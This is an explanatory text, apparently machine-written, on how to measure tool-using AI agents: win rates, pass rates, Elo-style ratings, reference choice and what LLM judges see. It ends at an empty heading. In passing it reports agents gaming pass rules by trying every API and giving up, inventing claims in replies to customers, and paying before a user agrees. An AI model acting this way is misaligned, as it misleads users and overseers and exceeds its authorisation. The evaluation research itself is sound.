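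The new measures are the solvable pass rate and the solvable win rate, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A solved task still beats an unsolved one, and the judge decides the other pairs. Guo and colleagues kept ToolBench's prompt for judging answers, so an agent that tries every API and gives up may still benefit from the old pass rules.

Even switching the judge from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another changed the pass rates considerably. In tests from February 2024, with an earlier version as the judge, GPT-4 Turbo with DFSDT had the highest pass rate at 73.2%. In the main results, which an April version scored in May, it had 60.6%, behind GPT-3.5 with DFSDT at 63.0%. Both versions appear to have judged the same attempts, because Guo and colleagues also date the attempts in the main results to February. They changed the judge after finding that the earlier version could give unstable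 evaluations.

### Separating passes from preferences

ToolEval's win rate has two parts because its rule has two stages. Let p be the agent's pass rate and q the reference's, both now based on the judge's labels rather than verified outcomes. Let w be the share of same-outcome pairs that the agent wins, counting a tie as half a win.

If the two agents' outcomes are independent, the agent passes alone on p(1 − q) of the tasks and wins all of them. Both pass on pq of the tasks and both fail on (1 − p)(1 − q), and the agent wins a share w of these. The total is

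win rate = p(1 − q) + w[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

Suppose the agent passes 40% of the tasks, the reference passes 50%, and the agent alone passes 20%. The agent wins that 20%. Both pass or both fail on another 50% of the tasks, and if the judge prefers the agent in 80% of those, it wins another 40% of the total. Its win rate is 60%, even though it passes fewer tasks than the reference.

Writing s for the share of pairs with the same outcome gives a more convenient form:

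win rate = 50% + (p − q)/2 + (w − 0.5)s.

The first two terms are the earlier formula for a perfect judge. The last term is what the judge's preferences add or subtract. The outcomes need to be independent only for estimating s, and therefore w.

The formula can be applied to StableToolBench's main results, where the reference, GPT-3.5 with ReACT, passed 46.6% of the tasks. Guo and colleagues call the two methods CoT and DFS in their tables. They do not report the last three columns below, which are calculations from their published averages:

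| Agent | Pass rate | Win rate | Points from passes | Points from preferences | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, ReACT | 53.1% | 71.3% | +3.3 | +18.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, DFSDT | 60.6% | 70.2% | +7.0 | +13.2 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), ReACT | 48.2% | 61.7% | +0.8 | +10.9 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), DFSDT | 63.0% | 64.7% | +8.2 | +6.5 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023), DFSDT | 62.2% | 59.8% | +7.8 | +2.0 | 0.54 |
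| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 54.6% | 46.1% | +4.0 | −7.9 | 0.34 |

GPT-4 Turbo with ReACT has the highest win rate in the table, but only 3.3 of its 21.3 points above 50% come from passing more tasks than the reference. The November version of GPT-3.5 has a pass rate nine points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's but a lower win rate. ToolLLaMA passes more tasks than the reference but loses to it in the pairwise comparison. Ranking the agents by win rate therefore gives a different order from ranking them by pass rate.

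The ToolLLaMA row uses figures that Guo and colleagues corrected in September 2024, after finding problems in the code that ran the model. Their corrected table lists ToolLLaMA's average win rate as 54.0%, but the six group scores in the same row average 46.1%. One of the groups has a score of 54.0%, so that figure was probably copied into the wrong column.

The values of w are approximate. The two agents' results are probably not independent, because a hard request or a badly simulated API tends to make both fail. In the most extreme case, GPT-4 Turbo with ReACT would pass every task that the reference passes, and its w would fall from 0.86 to 0.69. The same assumption lowers w for the November GPT-3.5 from 0.54 to 0.52, so the gap shrinks but remains. The averages also give each of the six groups equal weight despite their different sizes, and the pass rates include partial credit for some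 attempts. These problems are unlikely to remove a difference as large as 18 points against 2.

The preference for GPT-4 Turbo has at least two possible explanations, which these results can't distinguish. Its answers may have been better, since two attempts can both pass while one is more complete, and two failures can differ in how much they help the user. But the judge was also a GPT-4 Turbo model, and judges may favor text from models in their own family.

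The original ToolBench scores are weak evidence that quality mattered. With ChatGPT as the judge, the same calculation gives a w of 0.62 for GPT-4 with ReACT and 0.54 for ChatGPT with DFSDT, so a judge from the GPT-3.5 family also preferred GPT-4's attempts to some extent. However, the tasks and tools were different, and the agent was the older GPT-4, not GPT-4 Turbo.

A w close to 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the agents did equally well on the tasks where their outcomes matched or that the judge chose almost at random. In Qin and colleagues' results, every agent except the two chatbots that scored zero has an implied w between 0.40 and 0.62. Guo and colleagues found that the judge was right on only 56% of their comparisons, so this narrow range is not good evidence that the agents were similar.

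The calculation partly addresses the earlier worry about exploration. ChatGPT with DFSDT won 64.3% of its comparisons with ChatGPT using ReACT. Of the 14.3 points above 50%, 12.3 came from passes and only 2.0 from preferences. If the exploration criterion favored DFSDT, its effect on the preferences was small or was offset by something else. But the pass rules also reward trying every API, and the calculation can't show whether DFSDT gained an advantage from that.

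An evaluator who runs ToolEval can avoid most of this guesswork, because each pair already has two pass labels and, if they match, a verdict from the judge. It is enough to count the pairs in four groups: only the agent passed, only the reference passed, both passed, and both failed. If the judge's verdicts are listed separately for the last two groups, readers can see whether the agent won by solving more tasks, by solving them better, or by making better failed attempts.

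### Later versions

In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, the StableToolBench team (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) stopped reporting a win rate and replaced its simulator with MirrorAPI, a model it trained on about 95,000 pairs of API requests and responses. The team compared MirrorAPI with live APIs on 158 new requests. Agents passed about as often with MirrorAPI as with the real tools, but considerably less often when GPT-4o simulated the responses. The GPT-4o result is a reason for caution about the earlier simulator, which also relied on prompting a general-purpose model.

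Final answer completeness is reported alongside the solvable pass rate. Its judge receives only the request and the final answer, so an agent gets no credit for exploration, and an apology does not count as a solution. But the judge is prompted to assume that the information is accurate unless it contains a severe error that conflicts with common knowledge. An answer that invented a $164 hotel would probably pass. The measure avoids rewarding agents that give up, but false answers still need a separate check.

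The 2025 work also rescored ToolBench's published attempts, using GPT-4o as the judge and only the solvable tasks. The pass rates collapsed:

| Agent | Original pass rate | Rescored pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, DFSDT | 71.1% | 18.5% |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 66.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4, ReACT | 57.2% | 14.3% |
| ToolLLaMA, ReACT | 29.0% | 8.4% |

Guo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is probably much stricter than GPT-3.5, and they note that many tools were failing in these attempts. Removing the unsolvable tasks, which had passed automatically, may also have lowered the scores. They add that the models' relative ranking did not change. That is true of GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA when both use the same search method, but ToolLLaMA with DFSDT fell from second of four to last.

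The original comparison is still in use. Zhe, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction*, tested a method called RETO, which helps small models by offering them only a few tools at each step and repairing failed calls. They used StableToolBench's 765 tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with ReACT as the reference. By their count the reference passed 45.4%. They also published the raw wins, losses and ties for each group, which add up as follows:

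| Agent | Pass rate | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RETO | 49.5% | 394 | 355 | 16 | 52.5% |
| ToolLLaMA-7B, DFSDT | 47.1% | 421 | 343 | 1 | 55.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, RETO | 17.1% | 223 | 458 | 84 | 34.6% |

Qwen with RETO passes slightly more tasks than ToolLLaMA but has a slightly lower win rate. Zhe and colleagues reasonably call the two comparable on win rate. With 765 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a 2.6-point difference could easily be chance.

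LLaMA's score is easier to misread because its win rate is twice its pass rate, even though the judge's preferences did not help it. LLaMA passed 17.1% of tasks and its opponent passed 45.4%, so the perfect judge would have given LLaMA a win rate of about 36%, mostly from half-points for tasks that neither agent passed.

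## Choosing the reference output and the opponents

ToolEval compares every agent with a ChatGPT agent that uses ReACT, which passed only about 40% of the original ToolBench tasks. The same trajectories would have had lower win rates against a better opponent. An evaluator can compare agents with one fixed model, with the work of a human professional, or with one another, and the score means something different in each case.

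| Choice | What the score measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | How often the judge prefers the agent to that model | Hides differences between agents that are all much stronger, or all much weaker, than the reference |
| A professional's work | How often the agent's product beats or equals a professional's | Expensive to grade, and dependent on who did the work and with what tools |
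| A pool of rivals | How strong the agent is relative to the others in the pool | Needs many comparisons and has no fixed zero point |

### One fixed model

Using a fixed model as the reference requires the fewest runs and comparisons. The evaluator runs it once on every task and stores its outputs, so each new agent needs only one comparison per task. For tasks that depend on live data, however, the evaluator has to run the reference again alongside each new agent.

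The reference should also be about as strong as the agents under test. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of contests between pairs, shows why. It gives each agent a positive strength s, and the chance that agent i beats agent j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

An agent three times as strong as its opponent wins 75% of the time. Against a reference of strength 1, an agent of strength 50 wins 98% of the time and an agent of strength 100 wins 99%, so doubling the strength adds only one percentage point to the win rate.

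*WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ratings from GDPval-AA, a leaderboard that ranks agents on the GDPval tasks. To get realistic strengths, the table converts five of these ratings, with the weakest model, Qwen3.5-4B, set to 1. It then uses the strengths to calculate expected win rates against three possible references. The calculation ignores judge errors, which would pull real win rates towards 50%.

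| Agent | Strength | Against Qwen3.5-4B | Against GLM-5.2 | Against GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 290 | 99.7% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 144 | 99.3% | 72.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 55 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 26 | 96.4% | 32.4% | 8.4% |

GLM-5.3 is twice as strong as Kimi-K3. Over 220 tasks, it gets less than one extra win when Qwen3.5-4B is the reference, which no evaluator could tell from luck, but 26 extra wins when GLM-5.2 is the reference. A reference that is too strong makes weak agents hard to tell apart, because their win rates all approach 0%.

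With the perfect judge described earlier, the gap between two agents' win rates would be the same whatever the reference, so this problem would not arise. Real judges pick a winner in most of the comparisons that the perfect judge would call a tie, and a weak reference then loses almost every time.

It is therefore worth running a small pilot to find a reference that wins some comparisons and loses others against most of the agents. The reference will need replacing if the agents keep improving. Patwardhan and colleagues count the lack of an "upper limit" as an advantage of win rates, since an evaluator can always substitute a stronger reference. Doing so keeps the test useful, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, as happened when AlpacaEval changed its opponent.

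### When the ranking depends on the reference

A well-matched reference can still give a misleading ranking if the judge's preferences run in a circle. Suppose three agents each recommend a hotel to the Houston user, and the judge prefers whichever recommendation is better on at least two of three criteria:

| Agent | Price | Location | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Middle |
| B | Middle | Best | Worst |
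| C | Worst | Middle | Best |

A beats B on price and detail, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on location and detail. Preferences like these are called non-transitive. If A is the reference, C wins and B loses, so C ranks first and B last. If B is the reference, A ranks first and C last. The choice of reference reverses the order of B and C, even though the judge has applied one rule without error.

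*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such circles in AlpacaEval's chat instructions. The researchers took three models at a time, had a judge compare every pair in both orders, and counted the instructions on which its preferences were non-transitive. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the share was 4.0% for three models of clearly different quality and 8.5% for three similar ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21% to 23% whichever models they chose. A judge that flipped a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5 Turbo did little better than chance by this measure.

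Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor an answer for being first or second, caused some of the circles. But GPT-4 Turbo also produced circles on instructions where the order of the answers did not affect its preferences. Changing the prompt did not help much. A checklist reduced the circles slightly, while asking the judge to reason step by step or allowing it to declare ties increased them. *ELSPR* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, also describes the gains from these prompts as limited.

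Most circles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions. With GPT-4 Turbo judging each pair in both orders, they found no three models that beat one another in a circle overall. The averages were still inconsistent in smaller ways. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% when compared directly, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72% against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%. An evaluator would therefore rank GPT-4 Turbo above GPT-4o if the reference were Claude 3 Opus, but rank them equal if it were GPT-4o.

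To measure the effect on rankings, Xu and colleagues ranked 20 models 20 times, using each model in turn as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and any two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. These figures may make the disagreement look worse than it is, since one swap between neighbors moves two models. The tests used chat replies and judges that are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current judges reading agents' work. When two agents have similar win rates against one reference, the evaluator should compare them directly, or at least try a second reference, before ranking them.

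### A professional's work

When the reference is a human professional's work, the win rate is meaningful outside the benchmark because it measures the share of tasks on which the agent's work beats what an employer would otherwise have paid for.

GDPval, published in October 2025, is the leading example. OpenAI released 220 of its 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation, and Patwardhan and colleagues graded seven models on them. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times. Experts in the same occupation then saw the request and any accompanying files, and ranked and commented on two or more unlabeled outputs. Three experts graded each attempt.

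That makes nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model would take one expert about a year of full-time work, unless ranking several products at once saved time. Few evaluators can devote that much expert time to every new version of an agent.

The experts may sometimes have guessed which model made which product. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

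Pairs of experts agreed on 71% of the comparisons. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. Two graders choosing at random between a win and a loss would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were 21 points above chance and the grader 16. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts, and they do not provide automated results for all 220 tasks.

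The experts' reasons also matter when interpreting the win rate. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result and was particularly strong on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. An employer who can fix a slide's layout but can't easily check its figures might reasonably prefer GPT-5, despite its lower score.

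The Remote Labor Index, also from October 2025, uses a similar standard for freelance projects. People judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's, so a tie counts as meeting the standard. The resulting score is closer to a success rate than a win rate with half credit for ties would be, provided that the professional's work would have satisfied the client.

Professionals' work also changes as a reference when they adopt AI. Zeinali and colleagues compared GLM 5.2 with experts working with and without AI, and the experts using AI took about 23% less time. Switching the reference to these experts' work cut the net dollar value credited to GLM 5.2 per unit of energy by 70%, although GLM 5.2's outputs were identical. Anyone reporting a comparison with human work should therefore say when the professionals did it and what tools they used.

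Zeinali and colleagues avoided the cost of expert grading by using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as the judge. Its choices matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 84%, so this check can't show whether the judge is as reliable as an expert.

### A pool of rivals

A pool avoids depending on one opponent. Each agent meets several others, and the evaluator fits one strength per agent to all the results. If W_ij is the number of times agent i beat agent j, with a tie counted as half a win for each, the Bradley–Terry fit chooses the strengths that maximize

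the sum, over all ordered pairs, of W_ij × ln[s_i / (s_i + s_j)].

These are the strengths under which the observed results were most likely. Suppose agents A, B and C attempt the same 100 tasks, and the judge compares every pair:

| Pair | Result | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70–30 | 68.9% |
| A against C | 75–25 | 76.1% |
| B against C | 60–40 | 58.9% |

The calculation works as follows:

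1. Add up each agent's wins. A has 145, B has 90 and C has 65.
2. Start with equal strengths. Every agent should then win half of its 200 comparisons, or 100.
3. Raise the strength of any agent that won more than expected, and lower the strength of any that won less.
4. Repeat until every agent's expected wins equal its actual wins. Only ratios matter, so C can stay at 1. A ends at 3.18 and B at 1.43.

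The fitted win rates differ slightly from the observed ones because two free strengths can't reproduce these three results exactly. A beat B 70–30 and B beat C 60–40, which implies that A should beat C about 78% of the time. A actually won 75%, and the fit spreads this discrepancy over all three pairs.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

rating = 400 × log10(s) + a constant.

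If the constant places C at 1000, B has 1063 and A has 1201. The chance that agent i beats agent j then depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time, 200 points to 76%, and 400 points to 91%. Adding 500 to every rating would change none of these predictions, so the evaluator has to set the scale by giving one agent, called the anchor, a fixed rating.

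The model gives each agent a single strength rating, so it can't represent circular results. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60–40, every agent has 100 wins, so the model rates all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair. The ratings are a fair summary of the agents' overall records, but the predictions are wrong for every pair. Anyone using a pool should therefore keep the table of pairwise results as well as the ratings.

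Xu and colleagues compared all 20 models with one another and got a ranking slightly closer to the human one from Chatbot Arena than AlpacaEval's single reference gave. After adjustment for reply length, the rank correlation rose from 95.0% to 96.4% by one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% by another. This gain is small for the number of comparisons required. They also tested a method that needs fewer comparisons because it chooses each new model's opponents according to its results so far, as a chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. A new model joining 99 others would need about seven opponents instead of 99, and the rankings matched the human one almost as well.

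A pool can also be small. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, compared ways of giving an agent access to skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts. The agents produced documents, videos, web pages and similar work for 30 tasks. The judge saw each pair of outputs in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. This setup suits a developer who wants to rank several versions of one agent, but with 30 tasks, one changed verdict moves the result between two versions by more than three percentage points.

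### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs, uses a pool in place of GDPval's human reference. The current version is 2.1, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how it works:

1. Each agent attempts the 220 public tasks once, with web access and a computer on which it can run code. It has up to 250 turns.
2. A program pairs two agents' submissions for the same task. At first it balances the opponents, tasks and judges. Later it favors pairs of agents with similar ratings, because a result that is hard to predict provides more information.
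3. One judge compares the submissions without knowing which agents made them. The program draws it from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.
4. Artificial Analysis fits ratings to all the results, with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at its maximum reasoning setting, fixed at 1600.

There is no rubric, so the whole rating comes from comparisons. One of the panel's three judges decides each comparison, without a vote. Using different judges across the whole set should dilute any one judge's bias towards its own family of models, but it doesn't make an individual verdict more reliable.

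The panel and the anchor are both recent. The first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 2, which used a rotating panel of judges and set human performance at 1000. Version 2.1 replaced the human anchor with DeepSeek's model.

Artificial Analysis does not say why it dropped the human anchor, but the version 2 ratings suggest a good reason. Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1531. By the Elo formula, the judges should have preferred Fable 5's work to the human's about 99% of the time, and GPT-5.5's about 95% of the time. The human professional had become a weak reference, like Qwen3.5-4B in the earlier table.

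These percentages are calculated with a formula, not counted from matches, and may overstate the agents' lead over professionals. In October 2025, human experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The later models were better, but the judges had also changed from people to models, which may rate other models' work higher than an expert would. It is unclear from the ratings how much of the gain is due to each change.

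A rating means little without the leaderboard version. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 1890 on Artificial Analysis' original leaderboard to 1638 on version 2, and GPT-5.5 fell from 1769 to 1531. Both lost about 250 points, but the gap between them barely changed, from 121 to 107. An anchor also has to be an exact release of a model. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, rates a later release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1746, 146 points above the release that anchors the scale.

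Claude Opus 5.5 leads the same leaderboard with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The confidence intervals are about 26 points either way, so the order of these three is uncertain. Even if the ratings were exact, a model with a 10-point lead would win only 51% of the time.

Version 2.1 also changed the fitting method to Crowd-BT, a form of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. In its usual form, a judge has a quality η. If P is the Bradley–Terry chance that one submission is better, the chance that the judge picks it is

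ηP + (1 − η)(1 − P).

Suppose η is 0.9 and one agent leads another by 200 points. P is 76%, but the leading agent wins about 71% of the verdicts. Converting a Crowd-BT rating with the ordinary Elo formula therefore estimates the win rate if the judge made no errors, not the share of verdicts an evaluator would observe.

An evaluator can place a new agent on such a scale without joining the leaderboard. Zeng and colleagues did this for the models they trained, using two anchors to match their estimates to the official ratings. They estimated a rating of 1612 for their WorkPilot-27B, 12 points above the official rating of 1600 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But they used only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, and a different judge could easily shift a rating by that much, so this is not good evidence that their model is better.

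### AA-Briefcase

Artificial Analysis' other benchmark of office work, AA-Briefcase, combines comparisons with a rubric. It has 91 private tasks from four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. The agent has to find what it needs among large numbers of emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and other files, some of which contradict one another. Artificial Analysis scores three things in version 1.1:

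| Part | What the judge decides | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | Whether one submission meets each criterion, such as using the right evidence or reaching the right conclusion | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| Analytical quality | Which of two submissions has the deeper and better-structured analysis, or a tie | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Presentation | Which of two submissions looks more professional, or a tie | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash |

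As in GDPval-AA, each verdict comes from a single member of the panel. The same judge always grades a given rubric criterion, so a strict judge is equally strict with every agent.

With this division, the rubric mainly grades correctness, and the comparisons judge matters of degree. A well-presented report with the wrong conclusion can win a comparison on presentation but should lose marks on the rubric. GDPval-AA uses a single verdict for both kinds of judgment.

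Artificial Analysis partly undoes the separation in its headline score. It turns the rubric results into artificial matches between agents, then combines these with the two sets of comparisons into a single Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning fixed at 1000. A direct comparison of rubric results decides each artificial match, without another judge. But models produce the rubric verdicts, so errors in those verdicts carry over into the matches.

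Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 1811, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 1796. On GDPval-AA the order is reversed, with Opus at 1866 and Sonnet at 1838. Scores cannot be compared across the two benchmarks because their scales have different anchors.

### Why a rating gives no success rate

The fit uses only comparison results. Suppose agents A, B and C all fail every task, but A's failures are more useful than B's, and B's are more useful than C's. The judge could return the same 70–30, 75–25 and 60–40 as before, which would give ratings of 1201, 1063 and 1000. Three agents that all succeed, with A's work the most polished, could get the same ratings.

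The anchor does not solve this, because its rating of 1000 or 1600 is arbitrary rather than a measured level of success. Verifying the anchor's outcomes would not be enough either. Real judges also reward differences in quality, so the rating gap between two agents can be much larger or smaller than their success rates justify.

Pairwise ratings can show which agent is ahead, but not how often it completes a task in full. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 had both the highest rating and the highest rubric pass rate, yet it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three of the 91. This is a strict test, since work that misses one minor point may still be useful. But on 31 tasks, no model scored above 50% on the rubric, so even the best agents often fell well short.

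Rescaling can make a rating look like a success rate. To include AA-Briefcase in its overall index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, which turns Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1811 into 0.66. A different anchor or range would have produced a different number from the same work, so 0.66 does not mean that the model completed 66% of the tasks.

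## Choosing the judge's question and the evidence it sees

The verdict on the same two attempts can change with the question the judge is asked and the records it can read. Suppose two agents each book a suitable Houston hotel and send the group a correct note, but one pays before the user agrees. A judge that reads only the notes can't see this and may prefer the agent that paid early. The evaluator has to choose whether the judge compares the attempts or scores each one alone, which records it reads, and what guidance it gets.

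### Comparing or scoring

Scoring answers from 0 to 100 may be no more precise than choosing between two of them, because judges use few of the available numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 66.5% of the time. The study is about best-of-n selection, in which a system writes several answers and a judge picks one, but comparing an agent's output with a reference also requires the judge to tell apart two answers to one request.

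Landesberg then tried both methods on the same 7,000 pairs, using quality labels supplied with the data as the standard:

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judge tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the labels when neither tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with a tie counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 3,662 pairs where the labels favored one. When it compared the answers directly, it chose the favored one in 78.5% of these pairs. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the labels differed slightly to 94.1% where they differed a lot. So GPT-5 could often detect a difference that its scores did not show.

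Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found the opposite problem. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, judged 29 deliberately close pairs of answers 50 times each. When they scored the answers separately, both sides averaged more than 9 out of 10, and the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet the judges picked winners, and on average 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its own majority verdict. The order of the answers varied between trials, so position bias may explain some of this inconsistency.

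A simple model accounts for both findings. Suppose one answer is better by an amount d, and the judge perceives the difference with a random, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. If it has to pick a winner, then

P(picks the better answer) = Φ(d/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of 1.6σ gives 95% accuracy and a difference of 0.8σ gives 79%. With no difference at all, the judge picks each answer half the time.

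Scoring notes separately loses small differences when the judge rounds. A judge that would otherwise give two notes 86 and 87 gives both 85 if it uses only multiples of five. Comparing the notes directly can preserve that one-point difference, but when they are equally good, the judge's random error determines the winner.

The 78.5% figure excludes pairs with equal labels. Landesberg's published totals imply that about 520 pairs tied on both scores and labels, and that direct comparison still picked a winner in at least 60% of them. Yagubyan's study has no quality labels, so it can't show how many of the unstable picks were wrong. Scores above 9 also leave little room for a real difference to appear.

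If the judge picks at random between equal attempts, the win rate becomes less precise but not biased. When 50 of 100 pairs are equal, calling them all ties gives the agent 25 points, while random picks give it 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. A judge that consistently prefers some feature, such as longer notes, does more damage because the same agent may then win most of the equal pairs.

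When agents fail, the attempts being compared are often close in quality. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), judges were 7 to 10 points more accurate when comparing than when scoring. However, a judge used to train an agent was close to chance on the nearly equal failures that dominated early training. ToolEval has its judge make this kind of comparison whenever both agents fail.

Comparison doesn't always work better than scoring, either. Landesberg also had judges choose the best of four answers by scoring each one or comparing all six pairs. With GPT-4.1 mini, scoring achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement over a random choice, while comparison achieved only 12.3%. With GPT-5, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts, respectively, and the reason for the reversal is unclear. An evaluation with one reference output is closer to the two-answer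 test, where comparison did better.

A judge can also see both attempts and score each one. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MENLO*, where judges scored how closely answers in 47 language varieties matched what a native speaker would write. The researchers used the two scores to determine the winner or a tie. GPT-4.1 matched the human result 59.2% of the time when it saw both answers, and 41.7% when it scored them separately. All eight judges matched the human results more often when they saw both answers, and their scores were also more accurate. In an agent evaluation, this format also records when both attempts are poor.

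Pairwise comparison is best kept for matters of degree, such as which of two notes is clearer. A yes-or-no question like whether the user agreed to the booking needs a separate pass or fail judgment for each attempt.

### What the judge reads

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much a judge misses when it reads only the agent's reply. At a simulated support desk for refunds, the agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the item's policy, check eligibility, refund the exact amount or pass the case to a human, and then reply.

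A scripted agent produced correct runs, and a program made faulty copies by changing one thing in each. This gave 100 correct and 300 faulty runs whose labels needed no annotators. The same model, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, judged all 400 runs under two setups. In one it saw only the request and the reply, and in the other it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. The last two columns show how often it called a run faulty:

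| Change to a correct run | Final state | Reply | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Original | 33% | 0% |
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Right | Same | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Right | Same | 34% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Right in half | Same | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | Wrong | Same | 76% | 100% |
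| Stops before acting | Wrong | Changed | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Right | Changed | 50% | 18% |

The reply-only judge could not tell wrong refunds from correct ones, because it read the same text for each faulty run as for the correct run it was made from. It flagged 76% of the wrong refunds and the same share of the matching correct runs. The rate is this high only because the fault is limited to refund cases, where the judge often flagged correct replies too.

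Mohammadi therefore subtracts the judge's flag rate on the correct originals from its flag rate on the faults. On all four faults that leave the reply unchanged, the difference is zero for the reply-only judge and 100 points for the step-checking judge. Without this subtraction, an evaluator might choose a much worse judge, such as an 8-billion-parameter model that caught 99% of the faults by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including every correct one.

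A check of the final state would catch the 125 faults that produced the wrong outcome and miss the other 175.

The two setups differed in their instructions as well as their evidence, so Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. The judge needed to see the steps, and for some faults it also needed to be told to check them. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that skipped the eligibility check or paid the wrong amount, but it caught 32 of the 50 invented products and only 6 of the 50 repeated lookups. When it was told to check each step but couldn't see the steps, it again failed to separate faulty runs from correct ones.

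Even the step-checking judge barely checked the agent's reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge approved all six steps and declared the run correct with 92% confidence. It caught one of the test's four invented promises, a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs.

The result was also less one-sided for real mistakes than for injected ones. Mohammadi had a model handle 60 requests, and a rule checker found faults in 13 runs, all of them early stops. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 runs but also 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. The perfect scores in the table are for faults that break one rule at one step, and may not carry over to the messier failures of a real agent.

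When the agent produces files, the judge should open them. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks whose judge is itself an agent. The judge turns documents into page images to inspect layout and charts, since extracted text would lose the charts. It also runs code to read spreadsheet formulas, which an image would hide. It sees the files and the agent's final message but not the trajectory. Leaving out the trajectory is reasonable for a report that a client will use as delivered, but the judge would miss an unauthorized payment made during the task.

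### Reference answers

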